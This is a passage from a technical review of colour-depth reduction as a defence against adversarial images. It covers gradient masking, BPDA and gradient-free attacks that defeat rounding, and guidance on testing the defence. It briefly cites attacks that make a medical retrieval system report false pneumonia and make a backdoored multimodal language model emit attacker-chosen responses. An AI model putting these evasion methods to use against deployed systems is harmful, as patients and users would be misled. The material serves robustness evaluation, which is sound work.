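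On photographs, the outcome depends almost entirely on the attack, and rounding works least well against the fastest attacks. FGSM took 0.02 seconds per ImageNet image and BIM took 0.2 seconds, compared with more than 200 seconds for the $L_\infty$ version of CW. An attacker who ran BIM without knowing about the defence would have beaten it on 96 of 100 ImageNet images.

Rounding to 5 bits recovered even fewer images. On CIFAR-10, the share recovered from the $L_2$ version of CW aimed at the next class fell from 84% to 40%, and on ImageNet the share recovered from BIM fell to zero.

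Xu and colleagues also average over all the attacks, which gives 45% on CIFAR-10 and 52% on ImageNet at 4 bits. These averages depend mostly on which attacks were included, so they don't measure robust accuracy. An attacker free to try all eleven on each CIFAR-10 image would leave at most 7% of the images correctly classified. With only 100 images, a rate of 84% is also uncertain by about 7 points either way, so the gap between CW and BIM is real, but the rise from 15% to 21% for FGSM may be little more than chance.

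The study also tested a simple median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a 2 by 2 block. It recovered more images than 4-bit rounding for ten of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight of the nine on ImageNet, but it reduced accuracy on clean images more.

### Why a few large changes get through

On CIFAR-10, the $L_0$ version of CW altered only about 2% of the pixels, but its largest change averaged at least 0.65 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 166 grey values. Rounding to 4 bits moves a value by at most 8.5 grey values, so it can alter a change of that size by at most about 5%. On MNIST, black pixels that the attack turned white stayed white after rounding.

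The ImageNet figures of 38% and 67% for the same attack are therefore puzzling. Its largest changes there were about 0.9, and rounding can't have removed them. A likely explanation is that rounding also disturbs the 99.5% or more of pixels that the attacker left alone.

That disturbance is large. If values are evenly spread, rounding with a step of $s$ moves each one by $s/\sqrt{12}$ in the root-mean-square sense, so over $n$ values it adds an error with an $L_2$ size of about

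$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{12}}\,\sqrt{n}.$$

At 4 bits, $s$ is 1/15 on the 0 to 1 scale, so rounding changes a CIFAR-10 image by an $L_2$ distance of about 1.1 and an ImageNet image by about 7.5. The $L_2$ version of CW, aimed at the next class, made changes of 0.29 and 0.67 respectively. Rounding therefore moves a photograph several times further than the attack did, in a direction unrelated to the attack. When rounding restores the right label, it probably does so more by moving the image out of a small region that the model misclassifies than by recovering the original picture.

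### Why FGSM and BIM resist

Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM and BIM do well against their filters because these attacks make larger changes than the more advanced ones. They were explaining low detection rates, but the same explanation would apply equally to recovery. We can check it against their measurements. Sizes of changes are on the 0 to 1 scale, and confidence is the average probability that the classifier without a filter gave to its answer on the attacked images.

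| Data set | Attack | $L_\infty$ size | $L_2$ size | Confidence | Correct at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.016 | 0.863 | 85% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 0.008 | 0.368 | 95% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW $L_\infty$, next class | 0.012 | 0.446 | 98% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW $L_\infty$, least likely | 0.014 | 0.527 | 98% | 74% |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 0.008 | 3.009 | 64% | 5% |
| ImageNet | BIM | 0.004 | 1.406 | 99.7% | 4% |
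| ImageNet | CW $L_\infty$, next class | 0.006 | 1.312 | 90% | 66% |
| ImageNet | CW $L_\infty$, least likely | 0.010 | 1.909 | 81% | 79% |

FGSM fits the explanation, since its $L_2$ size is the largest in each half of the table, but size alone can't account for the BIM results. On CIFAR-10, BIM's changes are smaller than those of CW in both norms, yet less than half as many of its images recover. On ImageNet, BIM has the smallest $L_\infty$ size of the four attacks and an $L_2$ size between those of the two CW attacks, but 4% of its images recover, compared with 66% and 79% for those two.

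Another possible explanation is how far an attack goes past the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. CW keeps its change to the image as small as it can, so it stops soon after crossing the boundary, while BIM keeps increasing the loss after the answer has changed. In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, a short companion note about median filtering, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) suggested that CW's changes are easy to undo because they are so small.

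The evidence is mixed on whether rounding is less likely to recover images that an attack has pushed further past the decision boundary. Confidence describes the classifier's output and is a poor guide to how far an image would have to move before the answer changed back. Judged by confidence, FGSM images on ImageNet should recover most easily, but almost none do. DeepFool gives a rough idea of the distance because it looks for the smallest change that produces any wrong answer. Its changes had an average $L_2$ size of 0.235 on CIFAR-10 and 0.726 on ImageNet. BIM's were 1.6 and 1.9 times as large, and FGSM's were about four times as large. But the $L_\infty$ version of CW also made changes 1.5 to 2 times as large as those of the $L_2$ version aimed at the same class, and rounding still recovered most of its images.

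The two groups of attacks differ in whether they had a target. CW had to reach one particular class, which may occupy only a thin region near the image, while FGSM and BIM could go deep into whichever wrong class was nearest. Having no target is not enough for an attack to survive rounding, since DeepFool is also untargeted and 72% of its CIFAR-10 images recovered. Perhaps the attack must also overshoot the class boundary. That would fit all of these results, but it is a guess made after seeing them. An easy test would be to stop BIM as soon as the label changes, or give it a target, and then round the images.

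Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, came close to such a test. They strengthened standard attacks without accounting for the rounding. In the CW attack, $\kappa$ sets the margin by which the wrong class must beat the others, and Xu and colleagues had used 10. Raising it to 50 on CIFAR-10 increased the share of untargeted CW images that got past their combined detector from 32% to 96%.

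Getting past that detector means the classifier's output changes little when the image is filtered, which is not quite the same as staying misclassified after rounding. On MNIST the two are nearly equivalent, because the detector tolerates almost no change in the output. At $\kappa = 40$, 87% of untargeted CW images on MNIST got past it, so at least about that share must have stayed misclassified after rounding to 1 bit. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of distance past the boundary from that of the size of the perturbation, because both grow with $\kappa$. On CIFAR-10 the average $L_2$ size rose from 0.27 to 1.42 as $\kappa$ went from 10 to 50.

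### A comparison with adversarial training

Xu and colleagues used all 10,000 MNIST test images to compare rounding to 1 bit with adversarial training. Against FGSM at a budget of 0.3, rounding gave 93.03% accuracy and a network trained on FGSM images gave 92.38%. Against PGD at 0.4, rounding gave 87.60%, while a network trained on PGD images with a budget of 0.3 gave 14.84%. Combining the two gave 94.21%.

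This comparison makes rounding look better than it is. The attacks on the adversarially trained network used that network's own gradients, so they accounted for its whole defence, while the attacks on the rounded classifier ignored the rounding. The PGD comparison at 0.4 also exceeds the budget the adversarially trained network was trained to resist, whereas any pixel originally below 0.1 or above 0.9 still rounds correctly at that budget. The result for the two defences combined is more useful because it suggests that rounding adds some protection on digits even after adversarial training, at least until the attacker accounts for the rounding.

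### Three experiments on ImageNet

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested rounding to 3 bits on a widely used ImageNet network, ResNet-50. They compared it with four other ways of cleaning an image:

- JPEG compression at quality 75.
- Cropping, which averages the classifier's answers over 30 random crops, each enlarged to full size.
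- Total variance minimisation, which discards a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the smoothest image that fits the rest.
- Quilting, which replaces every small patch with a similar one from a library of a million clean patches.

The attacks were FGSM, an iterated version of it, DeepFool and the $L_2$ version of CW, all untargeted. Guo and colleagues measured attack strength as the $L_2$ size of the perturbation divided by that of the image, and tested strengths up to about 0.08. For iterated FGSM, a strength of 0.075 corresponds to an $L_\infty$ budget of about 8 grey values. They published the results for rounding as curves, without percentages, so only the broad ranking is easy to cite.

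In the first experiment, the attacker had the ordinary network but did not know about the cleaning. Cropping restored accuracy to between 40% and 60%, out of an expected maximum of 76%, while total variance minimisation and quilting restored it to between 30% and 40%. Cropping did better partly because the network had been trained on random crops, but it had not been trained on images rounded to 8 levels. A low score for rounding may therefore mean that the attack survived, or just that the network classifies rounded images poorly.

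To remove that handicap, Guo and colleagues trained a separate network for each method on images cleaned by that method, then tested it on the same attacked images as before. Every method, including rounding, did much better, and quilting now withstood 80% to 90% of attacks. They call this setting black-box because the attacker never had access to the retrained networks.

They then gave the attacker access to those networks but still hid the cleaning step. Cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting kept accuracy at up to about 50%. They called rounding and JPEG "weak defenses".

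The last two experiments used the same retrained networks and the same rounding, and differed only in which network the attacker targeted. Most of the protection in the second experiment must therefore have come from the attacker targeting the wrong network. A newly trained, ordinary ResNet-50 might have resisted some of those images without rounding, but the study did not include this control.

Guo and colleagues attribute the weakness of rounding to its predictability, since the three stronger methods all involve chance. That is plausible, but those methods also alter the picture far more, so the comparison can't show whether chance or the larger alteration made them stronger. Rounding to 3 bits changes a pixel value by at most 18 grey levels, while quilting discards all the attacker's pixels.

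### Transferred attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on transferred attacks, which an attacker builds on a substitute network and then uses on another, often test the attacks against colour-depth reduction. Peng, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack*, count it among seven "state-of-the-art" defences for ImageNet, and *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) includes it among nine. It is labelled "Bit-Red" there, but *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes Bit-Red as colour-depth reduction together with smoothing, so a score under that name may not measure the effect of rounding alone.

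Attacks that ignore rounding have become much better suited to getting through a filter. The method of Peng and colleagues raises the loss at random points around the attacked image as well as at the image itself, so that nearby images are misclassified too. Without rounding, images made this way on ResNet-50 fooled eight networks, including ResNet-50 itself and two adversarially trained networks, 84.6% of the time on average, compared with 64.9% for an older attack. Rounding also moves an image to a nearby point, so an attack that withstands small random changes may be weakened less by it than CW is.

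Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Medusa*, tested colour-depth reduction on a system rather different from an image classifier, one that takes a chest X-ray, looks up matching medical reports and has a language model write a diagnosis. Their attack altered X-rays of healthy patients so that the system would report pneumonia. With colour-depth reduction in place, it succeeded 55% of the time with one language model and 51% with another, while two older attacks succeeded between 21% and 29% of the time. Without any defence, success at a budget of 8/255 ranged from 57% to 98% depending on the system's components. The paper does not break down the defended results in the same way, so it is unclear how much the rounding reduced the attack's success.

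Two further results show that such tests can reveal little about the defence. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) found that rounding had limited impact on attacks against programs that locate or outline objects. But it rounded to 6 bits, which changes a pixel value by at most 2 grey levels, so the finding hardly applies to rounding to 4 bits or fewer. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports that its attack on CIFAR-10 beat rival attacks by an average of 18.3 percentage points against JPEG and rounding, but this lead doesn't show how many images the rounding protected.

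### Using the result of an unaware test

Rounding is easy to try because Xu and colleagues released their models, attacks and filters as an open-source toolkit, EvadeML-Zoo, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox also includes the method. This also makes it easy to produce a result that overstates the defence's strength, and secondary accounts can exaggerate it further. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) lists colour-depth reduction among the transformations that Guo and colleagues found "surprisingly effective", especially after retraining, but leaves out the later experiment in which colour-depth reduction was weak.

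If BIM defeats the defence without accounting for the rounding, an attacker who does account for it can do at least as well by running BIM unchanged, so a bad result in this test is close to final. A good result supports only the claim that images made by a particular attack, at a particular strength and on a particular network, usually lose their effect when rounded. That has some value to an operator who mainly expects images made for other systems by people who know nothing about this one. A good result does not establish robust accuracy, and *Adversarial Example Defenses* reported getting past both rounding and smoothing with attacks designed for them.

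Testers should run BIM or PGD at several perturbation budgets as well as CW, and report each attack separately with its undefended baseline. If the classifier has been retrained on rounded images, they should craft the attacks against the retrained network. Otherwise the score will include any protection that comes from crafting them against a different network.

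## Testing against attacks that account for the rounding

An attacker who knows about the rounding can attack the whole defended system, $F(T(x))$, instead of the classifier $F$ alone. The obvious method is to run FGSM or PGD on that system as usual. This nearly always fails, but not because the system is robust.

### Why an ordinary gradient attack stalls

For the defended system, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss as

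$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} J\big(F(T(x))\big) = T'(x_i)\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial T_i},$$

where $T'(x_i)$ is the slope of the rounding rule at pixel value $x_i$. Plotted as a graph, rounding is a staircase. Its slope is zero between thresholds and undefined at them, and standard software returns zero there too. The whole gradient is therefore zero, even for an image that sits right next to a misclassified one.

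FGSM multiplies the budget by the sign of the gradient, which is now zero, so it returns the original image. BIM does the same. PGD never leaves its random starting point, so it only adds random noise. CW minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for correct classification. Since the penalty has no gradient, the optimiser shrinks the change to zero. In all four cases, a tester would record close to clean accuracy at almost any budget.

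But the reachable set is as large as before and still contains the misclassified images. The attacker has only lost the usual way of finding them. Researchers call this gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "shattered gradients" for cases like rounding, where a step in the defence has no usable slope. They examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, all of which were said, without proof, to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on some kind of gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of those completely and one partly.

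### Searching without the rounding, then checking with it

One way around the problem is to leave the rounding out of the search and use it only to check the results. *Adversarial Example Defenses* reports an attack of this kind on 100 random test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, minus those the classifier already got wrong. The optimiser minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,P\big(F(x')\big)$$

on the network without rounding. Here $P$ is a penalty that falls as the classifier's output moves towards a wrong answer, and $c$ sets its weight. After each step, the program rounds the current image and checks whether the classifier now gets it wrong. The search restarts several times from randomly perturbed copies of the original, and the attacker keeps the successful image closest to the original.

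On MNIST, the results were as follows.

| Bits | Attack succeeded | Average $L_2$ change |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (no rounding) | 100% | 1.38 |
| 4 | 100% | 1.39 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.43 |
| 2 | 99% | 1.69 |
| 1 | 100% | 3.86 |

On CIFAR-10 at 3 bits, the attack also succeeded on every image, with an average change of 0.945, compared with 0.214 without rounding.

The defence fails if judged by the attack's success rate. The altered photographs also still look normal, since an $L_2$ change of 0.945 spread over 3,072 values is typically about 4 grey levels each. But rounding made the attacker change the images about 2.8 times as much on MNIST at 1 bit, and 4.4 times as much on CIFAR-10 at 3 bits. On MNIST, nearly all of the increase comes at 1 bit, and it is negligible at 3 bits or more. An attacker limited to small $L_2$ changes would presumably fail more often where the increase is large.

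The strength of the second reading depends on the quality of the search. The gradients came from a network without rounding, so they carried no information about which pixels were close to a threshold. According to the paper, the method relies on the optimiser "stumbling across images" that stay misclassified after rounding. The distances are therefore upper bounds on the change an attacker needs. A better search could lower them, and the factors of 2.8 and 4.4 would probably shrink too, since the search without rounding already had exact gradients.

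The same paper describes an alternative attack that searches the rounded images directly. For every value in the image, the program keeps a probability for each permitted level. It draws a rounded image from these probabilities, then uses a technique called Gumbel-Softmax to compute gradients, which shift the probabilities towards images the classifier gets wrong. This attack also succeeded on every image, but with larger average changes, about 7.5 on MNIST at 1 bit and 2.32 on CIFAR-10 at 3 bits.

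Much of that distance comes from the rounding itself. The search produces an image that is already rounded, and rounding the clean images alone moves them by about 2.6 and 2.27 respectively. An attacker does not need to submit a rounded image, so they could shorten the distance by moving each pixel back towards its original value, as long as it still rounds to the same level. The published distances do not include this reduction.

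### BPDA with the identity as stand-in

BPDA, which Athalye and colleagues introduced, keeps the rounding in the search but replaces its slope. In the forward pass, the program rounds the image as the defender would and computes the real system's loss. In the backward pass, which computes the gradient, it treats the rounding as some smooth function that behaves similarly. The simplest choice is the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. This gives

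$$\nabla_x J\big(F(T(x))\big) \approx \nabla_z J\big(F(z)\big)\Big|_{z=T(x)}.$$

The attacker computes the classifier's ordinary gradient at the rounded image and uses it to change the unrounded one. Treating the rounding as if it had a slope of 1 is sensible because, when values are evenly spread, rounding preserves the average size of a shift. The attacker keeps the altered image at full precision between steps, so changes too small to cross a rounding threshold individually can add up until they cross it.

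As a simple example, suppose a classifier takes two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the defence rounds each to 4 bits, so the levels are multiples of 17 on the 0 to 255 scale. The classifier computes the score $x_1 + 2x_2 - 210$ and answers A if it is positive and B otherwise.

1. The image (100, 60) rounds to (102, 68). Its score is 102 + 136 - 210 = 28, so the answer is A.
2. The true gradient of the score is (0, 0), because a tiny change to either pixel leaves the rounded image as it was.
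3. With the identity as stand-in, the gradient is (1, 2). To lower the score, the attacker moves both pixels down by a step of, say, 4, which gives (96, 56).
4. This rounds to (102, 51). The score is now 102 + 102 - 210 = -6, and the answer changes to B.

The change to the first pixel had no effect after rounding, since 96 and 100 both round to 102. The second pixel only had to drop below the threshold at 59.5. The attacker can therefore replace the altered image with (100, 59), which rounds to the same values and reduces the $L_2$ size of the change from 5.7 grey values to 1.

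With a linear classifier, an attack unaware of the rounding would have moved the pixels in the same direction as BPDA, because the gradient of $F$ is the same everywhere. In a neural network, the gradient varies from image to image. BPDA computes it at the rounded image, which the classifier processes, and recomputes it after each step. An unaware attack computes it at an image that may differ from the rounded one by up to half the gap between colour levels in every value.

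BPDA's approximate gradients make each step less accurate, so it often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. Athalye and colleagues ran each attack for 100 to 10,000 iterations, depending on how many it needed to converge. They also found it important to keep the real defence in the forward pass. Using the smooth stand-in in both directions was useless against one of the other defences they studied and many times less effective against another. The search in *Adversarial Example Defenses* comes close to this approach, because it drops the rounding in both directions and uses it only to check the result. This is another reason to expect that its distances could be improved.

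### BPDA with soft rounding

Chen and colleagues used a stand-in that resembles the staircase more closely. For $k$ levels $c_1, \dots, c_k$, it is

$$g(x) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t\, e^{-\alpha |x-c_t|}}{\sum_{t=1}^{k} e^{-\alpha |x-c_t|}}, \qquad c_t = \frac{t-1}{k-1}.$$

This is a weighted average of all the levels, with more weight on nearer ones. As $\alpha$ grows, the nearest level dominates and $g$ approaches the rounding rule. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and to 0.1 for photographs. The value of 0.1 makes most sense if the photographs' pixels are on the 0 to 255 scale. The equivalent value on the 0 to 1 scale is 25.5.

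With two levels, the formula simplifies to an S-shaped curve,

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\alpha(x-1/2)}}.$$

At $\alpha = 10$, its slope is 5 at the threshold but only about 0.0009 for a pure black or white pixel. The gradient is therefore largest for pixels near the threshold, where a small change can alter the rounded value.

For the most common kind of test, however, this refinement makes no difference. The standard $L_\infty$ version of PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Soft rounding always has a positive slope, so it changes the size of an entry but never its sign, and PGD takes the same steps as it would with the identity. Soft rounding can help in attacks that use the size of the gradient, such as $L_2$ attacks. It can also help when the defence rounds whole colours instead of separate channels, because a change in one channel may then alter all three. For ordinary colour-depth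 reduction, an $L_\infty$ attack using the identity should therefore also be able to lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 16 levels to the 6.7% measured with soft rounding.

### The ImageNet defences of Guo and colleagues

Guo and colleagues had tested 3-bit rounding only against attackers who did not know about it. Athalye and colleagues attacked all five of Guo's image-cleaning methods with full knowledge of each. For rounding and JPEG compression, they used BPDA with the identity function as the approximation. For random cropping, they averaged the gradient over many crops, and for total variance minimisation and quilting they combined the two techniques. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet images and an Inception v3 network with 78% clean accuracy, and each attack had to make the network output a randomly chosen wrong class.

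The attack succeeded on every image and reduced accuracy to 0% for "the strongest defense", using the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered, a perturbation with 1% of the image's $L_2$ size. The paper gives the equivalent root-mean-square change as 0.05 in the text but 0.005 in its table of results. The smaller figure must be right, since typical pixel values are around 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale and 1% of that is 0.005. This is little more than one grey level per pixel.

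Athalye and colleagues did not publish a separate figure for rounding, but it probably would not have withstood their attack, because it was one of the two weakest methods in the original study. *Feature Distillation* (2018), which proposes a modified form of JPEG as a defence, tested rounding directly, using the released BPDA code with 100 iterations on the same type of network. Rounding gave no protection, and neither did quilting or total variance minimisation.

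Ordinary JPEG did somewhat better in that test. Lowering its quality setting from 75 to 10 raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 45%, while clean accuracy fell to 61%. Some of this apparent robustness may come from a weakness in the attack, which approximates compression with the identity even though heavy compression alters the picture a lot. The identity approximates rounding much better, because rounding never moves a value by more than half a step.

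### Attacks that need no gradient

An attacker can also avoid the problem by using only the system's outputs. One method nudges pixels and estimates the gradient from how the classifier's scores change. The nudge must be large enough to cross a rounding threshold. At 4 bits, raising a value by 1 changes its level only about once in 17 times, but raising it by 17 moves it up a level every time, unless it is already at the top. A tester who leaves the nudge at a tiny default will again get gradient estimates of zero and may wrongly conclude that the defence also withstands attacks that use only outputs.

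Other attacks search by trial and error. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022) tested one such attack on images rounded to 3 bits, using only images that the defended classifier had labelled correctly. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of the CIFAR-10 images and 100% of the ImageNet images.

*Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that have no gradient even without a defence. A weightless network compares each pixel with one or more thresholds, groups the resulting ones and zeros, and looks up the groups in tables of patterns stored during training. The paper calls each threshold a "bit", so its 6-bit setting has seven levels, not 64.

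Their attack on MNIST digits uses simulated annealing. It picks a pixel at random and moves it just across one of the neighbouring thresholds. If this narrows the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, the attack keeps the move. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes also keeps a move that widens the lead, though less and less often as the search goes on. With an $L_2$ budget of 3 and at most 5,000 moves per image, the results on 200 test images were as follows.

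| Levels | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| 2 | 62.0% |
| 3 | 75.5% |
| 5 | 90.0% |
| 7 | 95.0% |

These rates include the roughly 5% of images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, but leaving those out changes the figures by less than 2 points.

The budget explains most of the trend. With two levels, the attacker has to move a black pixel by 0.5 to cross the threshold, so an $L_2$ budget of 3 can change only 36 such pixels, though that was still enough for the attack to succeed on most digits. With seven levels, the lowest threshold is at 1/7, and the same budget can change 441.

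The same classifier looked much more robust under weaker tests. With five levels, random noise of the same $L_2$ size reduced accuracy only from 94.8% to 93.8%. Coutinho and colleagues also trained an ordinary neural network to imitate the classifier and attacked the imitation. Depending on the attack, between 17% and 31% of the images that fooled the imitation also fooled the original. The noise result is directly comparable with the search, but the results of these attacks are not, because the attacks had an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.15. Weightless networks may be unusually fragile, so 62% should not be taken as a forecast for an ordinary network with 1-bit rounding.

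### A two-level MNIST classifier under three norms

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, ran the most thorough of these tests on an ordinary kind of network. They trained and tested one network on digits rounded to pure black and white, and compared it with a plain network and with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. All three had clean accuracy between 98.5% and 99.1%.

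Schott and colleagues attacked each network in many ways and kept the smallest successful change for each image. For the rounded network, the gradient attacks used a "straight-through estimator", which is the same as BPDA with the identity. Other attacks used estimated gradients, images transferred from a substitute network, or only the classifier's final answer. They then trimmed the results as in the two-pixel example, by setting each pixel to either its original value or the threshold.

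Each entry below gives the median size of the smallest successful change, followed by the accuracy that remained within the stated budget.

| Norm and budget | Plain network | Rounded to 1 bit | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, 0.3 | 0.08 / 0% | 0.34 / 64% | 0.34 / 88% |
| $L_2$, 1.5 | 1.1 / 8% | 0.9 / 3% | 1.4 / 35% |
| $L_0$, 12 pixels | 9 / 19% | 11 / 38% | 4 / 0% |

Rounding gives real protection under $L_\infty$, quadrupling the median change and raising accuracy from 0% to 64%. Schott and colleagues conclude that the adversarially trained network performs "not much better" than simple rounding. This is true of the median, but the trained network's accuracy at 0.3 is 24 points higher. With rounding, the median change is 0.34, which is less than the 0.5 needed to flip a pure black or white pixel. For half of the digits, the attacker could therefore succeed by flipping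 only the greyish pixels, which are mostly at the edges of the strokes.

Under $L_2$, the rounded network did slightly worse than the plain one, probably because rounding turns a change of 0.5 in a black pixel, just enough to reach the threshold, into a change of 1. A median perturbation of 0.9 can flip about three pure black pixels, or a larger number of grey ones.

This also suggests that the average of 3.86 from *Adversarial Example Defenses* is too high. In that search, the attacker had to change a digit 2.8 times as much after rounding to 1 bit, whereas Schott and colleagues found no increase. The two studies used different networks, one reports averages and the other medians, and Schott and colleagues trained their network on rounded digits. But the distances were similar without rounding (1.38 and 1.1) and differed by a factor of four with it, so most of that gap probably comes from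 the better search and the trimming. None of the studies here makes the same comparison for CIFAR-10, so the factor of 4.4 there may also be much too high.

The $L_0$ result modestly favours rounding, but a median change of 11 pixels out of 784 is still small. Adversarial training made the network more fragile under this norm because the network had learned to resist only $L_\infty$ changes.

The results for individual attacks show how easily a single one can mislead. These are the accuracies of the rounded network at the $L_2$ budget of 1.5:

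| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Boundary Attack (uses only the final answer) | 84% |
| Pointwise Attack (uses only the final answer) | 71% |
| Images transferred from a substitute network | 38% |
| BIM with the straight-through estimator | 11% |
| DeepFool with estimated gradients | 5% |
| Best attack for each image | 3% |

A tester who ran only the Boundary Attack would have reported a robust accuracy of 84% for a network whose actual robust accuracy is at most 3%. The tester might have had good reason to trust the attack, because it was the best of the $L_2$ attacks against the adversarially trained network.

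### Two tests from 2026

The difference between unaware and adaptive attacks is just as large in systems that are not classifiers. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested rounding on a language model that accepts images. The attacker had already tampered with one of the model's components, and an attack succeeded if an altered image made the model produce a response the attacker had chosen. The $L_\infty$ budget was 32 on the 0 to 255 scale.

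| Bits per channel | Unaware attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 5 | 82.0% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 99.0% |

The adaptive attack again used the straight-through estimator. Wang and colleagues saved the resulting images and applied the same rounding as before, so the attack was tested against the real defence. At 4 bits, the defence would have looked perfect if they had tested only the unaware attack.

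The budget of 32 is nearly twice the 4-bit step of 17, so the attacker could move almost any value by at least one level. Rounding can't have erased a perturbation of that size. More probably, the attack that didn't include the rounding depended on precise pixel values, which the rounding changed, and an attacker who included the rounding in the search easily found images that didn't depend on such precise values.

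*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, a study of a filter modelled on the retina, also tested 3-bit rounding as a baseline, using image classifiers and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10. The altered images were made using the network alone, and the rounding or the retina filter was applied afterwards, so the flat slope of the rounding did not remove the gradient the attacks needed. This also means that the attacks did not account for the rounding, but accuracy with it still fell to about 20% under FGSM and 10% under PGD.

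(The paper's formula for the rounding, read literally, reduces to rounding each value to 0 or 1. The intended rule was probably $\mathrm{round}(8x)/8$, which has nine levels.)

The retina filter kept accuracy between 44% and 68% in the same PGD test, depending on the network. But when the experimenters rewrote the filter so that gradients could pass through it, FGSM and PGD succeeded and the filter lost its advantage over rounding. They concluded that it had probably been masking the true gradient. The filter is therefore more robust than rounding only against attackers who account for neither defence.

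### Signs that a test was too weak

Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms of masked gradients, and the experiments above suggest a few more. Each symptom is a good reason to distrust a high score for a rounding defence, though a test can be too weak without showing any of them.

- The attacked images are identical to the originals, or differ only by the random starting noise. The gradient is probably zero, which a tester can confirm by counting its non-zero entries.
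- FGSM does more damage than PGD. Many small steps should do at least as well as one large one, so the longer attack has probably got stuck.
- Images transferred from another network do more damage than a white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker has more information.
- Random noise produces errors within a budget where the gradient attack finds none.
- Accuracy stops falling as the budget grows. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, and the classifier must then give them all the same answer. Accuracy at that budget can't exceed about 10% on CIFAR-10, at any colour depth.
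- The attack used a smooth stand-in for the rounding in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, so it was searching for errors in a different system.
- The attack took only a few steps. Chen and colleagues used a single step against their ordinarily trained ImageNet network, which scored 27.5% without any rounding.
- The tester reports one attack, or an average over several, instead of the best attack for each image.
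- The only norm is $L_\infty$ and the images are nearly black and white. This is the combination that suits rounding best, and the same classifier may have almost no robustness under $L_2$.

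## Choosing the number of levels

Using fewer levels leaves an attacker fewer values to change, but it also removes more detail from the image. A defender therefore needs to measure each candidate depth's accuracy on clean images and its accuracy under an attack that accounts for the rounding. The defender can discard any depth if another has higher accuracy on both measures.

The plot should also include the classifier without rounding and an adversarially trained classifier without rounding, since a defender could use either instead. All the points must use the same norm and perturbation budget. The tester must rerun the attack at each depth, because an image that fools the classifier at 16 levels may not fool it at 8.

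Most recent robustness figures come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three of them use gradients, so they make no progress against a classifier that rounds its input colours unless the tester supplies BPDA's substitute gradient.

### The cost on clean images

On MNIST, Xu and colleagues found that rounding to 1 bit lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.33%, or ten more mistakes in 10,000 digits. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94.84% to 94.55% at 5 bits and 93.11% at 4 bits. On ImageNet, it fell from 69.70% to 69.40% at 5 bits and 68.00% at 4 bits.

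At 4 bits, the CIFAR-10 error rate rises from 5.16% to 6.89%, an increase of about a third. The ImageNet figures are all whole tenths of a percentage point, which suggests a sample of about 1,000 images. If so, the loss at 5 bits means that three more images were misclassified.

Chen and colleagues used as few as 2 levels. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy each team's ordinarily trained networks lost when tested on rounded images, which were not used in training.

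| Levels | CIFAR-10, Xu | CIFAR-10, Chen | ImageNet, Xu | ImageNet, Chen | GTSRB, Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 1.73 | 2.30 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.20 |
| 8 | – | 11.35 | – | 6.40 | 2.29 |
| 2 | – | 56.71 | – | 43.70 | 35.44 |

The two teams used different networks, but their results agree closely. On photographs, rounding to 32 levels lowers accuracy by almost nothing, and rounding to 16 lowers it by about two points. Below 16 levels, accuracy falls quickly. Rounding does less harm to accuracy on traffic signs, perhaps because they consist of large shapes in a few flat colours.

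Much of the accuracy loss occurs because the network was not trained on rounded images, and further training on them removes that part. At 8 levels, retraining raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 83.66% to 92.27%. At 2 levels, it raised accuracy from 38.30% to 80.38%, still 14.6 points below the 95.01% achieved without rounding. The remaining loss is probably due to information destroyed by rounding. Ding and colleagues trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10 images with every channel value set to 0 or 1, and it reached almost the same accuracy, 80.3%.

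The networks in the table date from 2018 or earlier, so their accuracy losses are only a rough guide to what a current network would lose. Some common training recipes already include posterised images (images reduced to a few colour levels), and a network trained that way may lose less accuracy. Measuring the accuracy lost on clean images takes one pass over the test set at each depth, so there is little reason to rely on someone else's figure.

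### CIFAR-10, level by level

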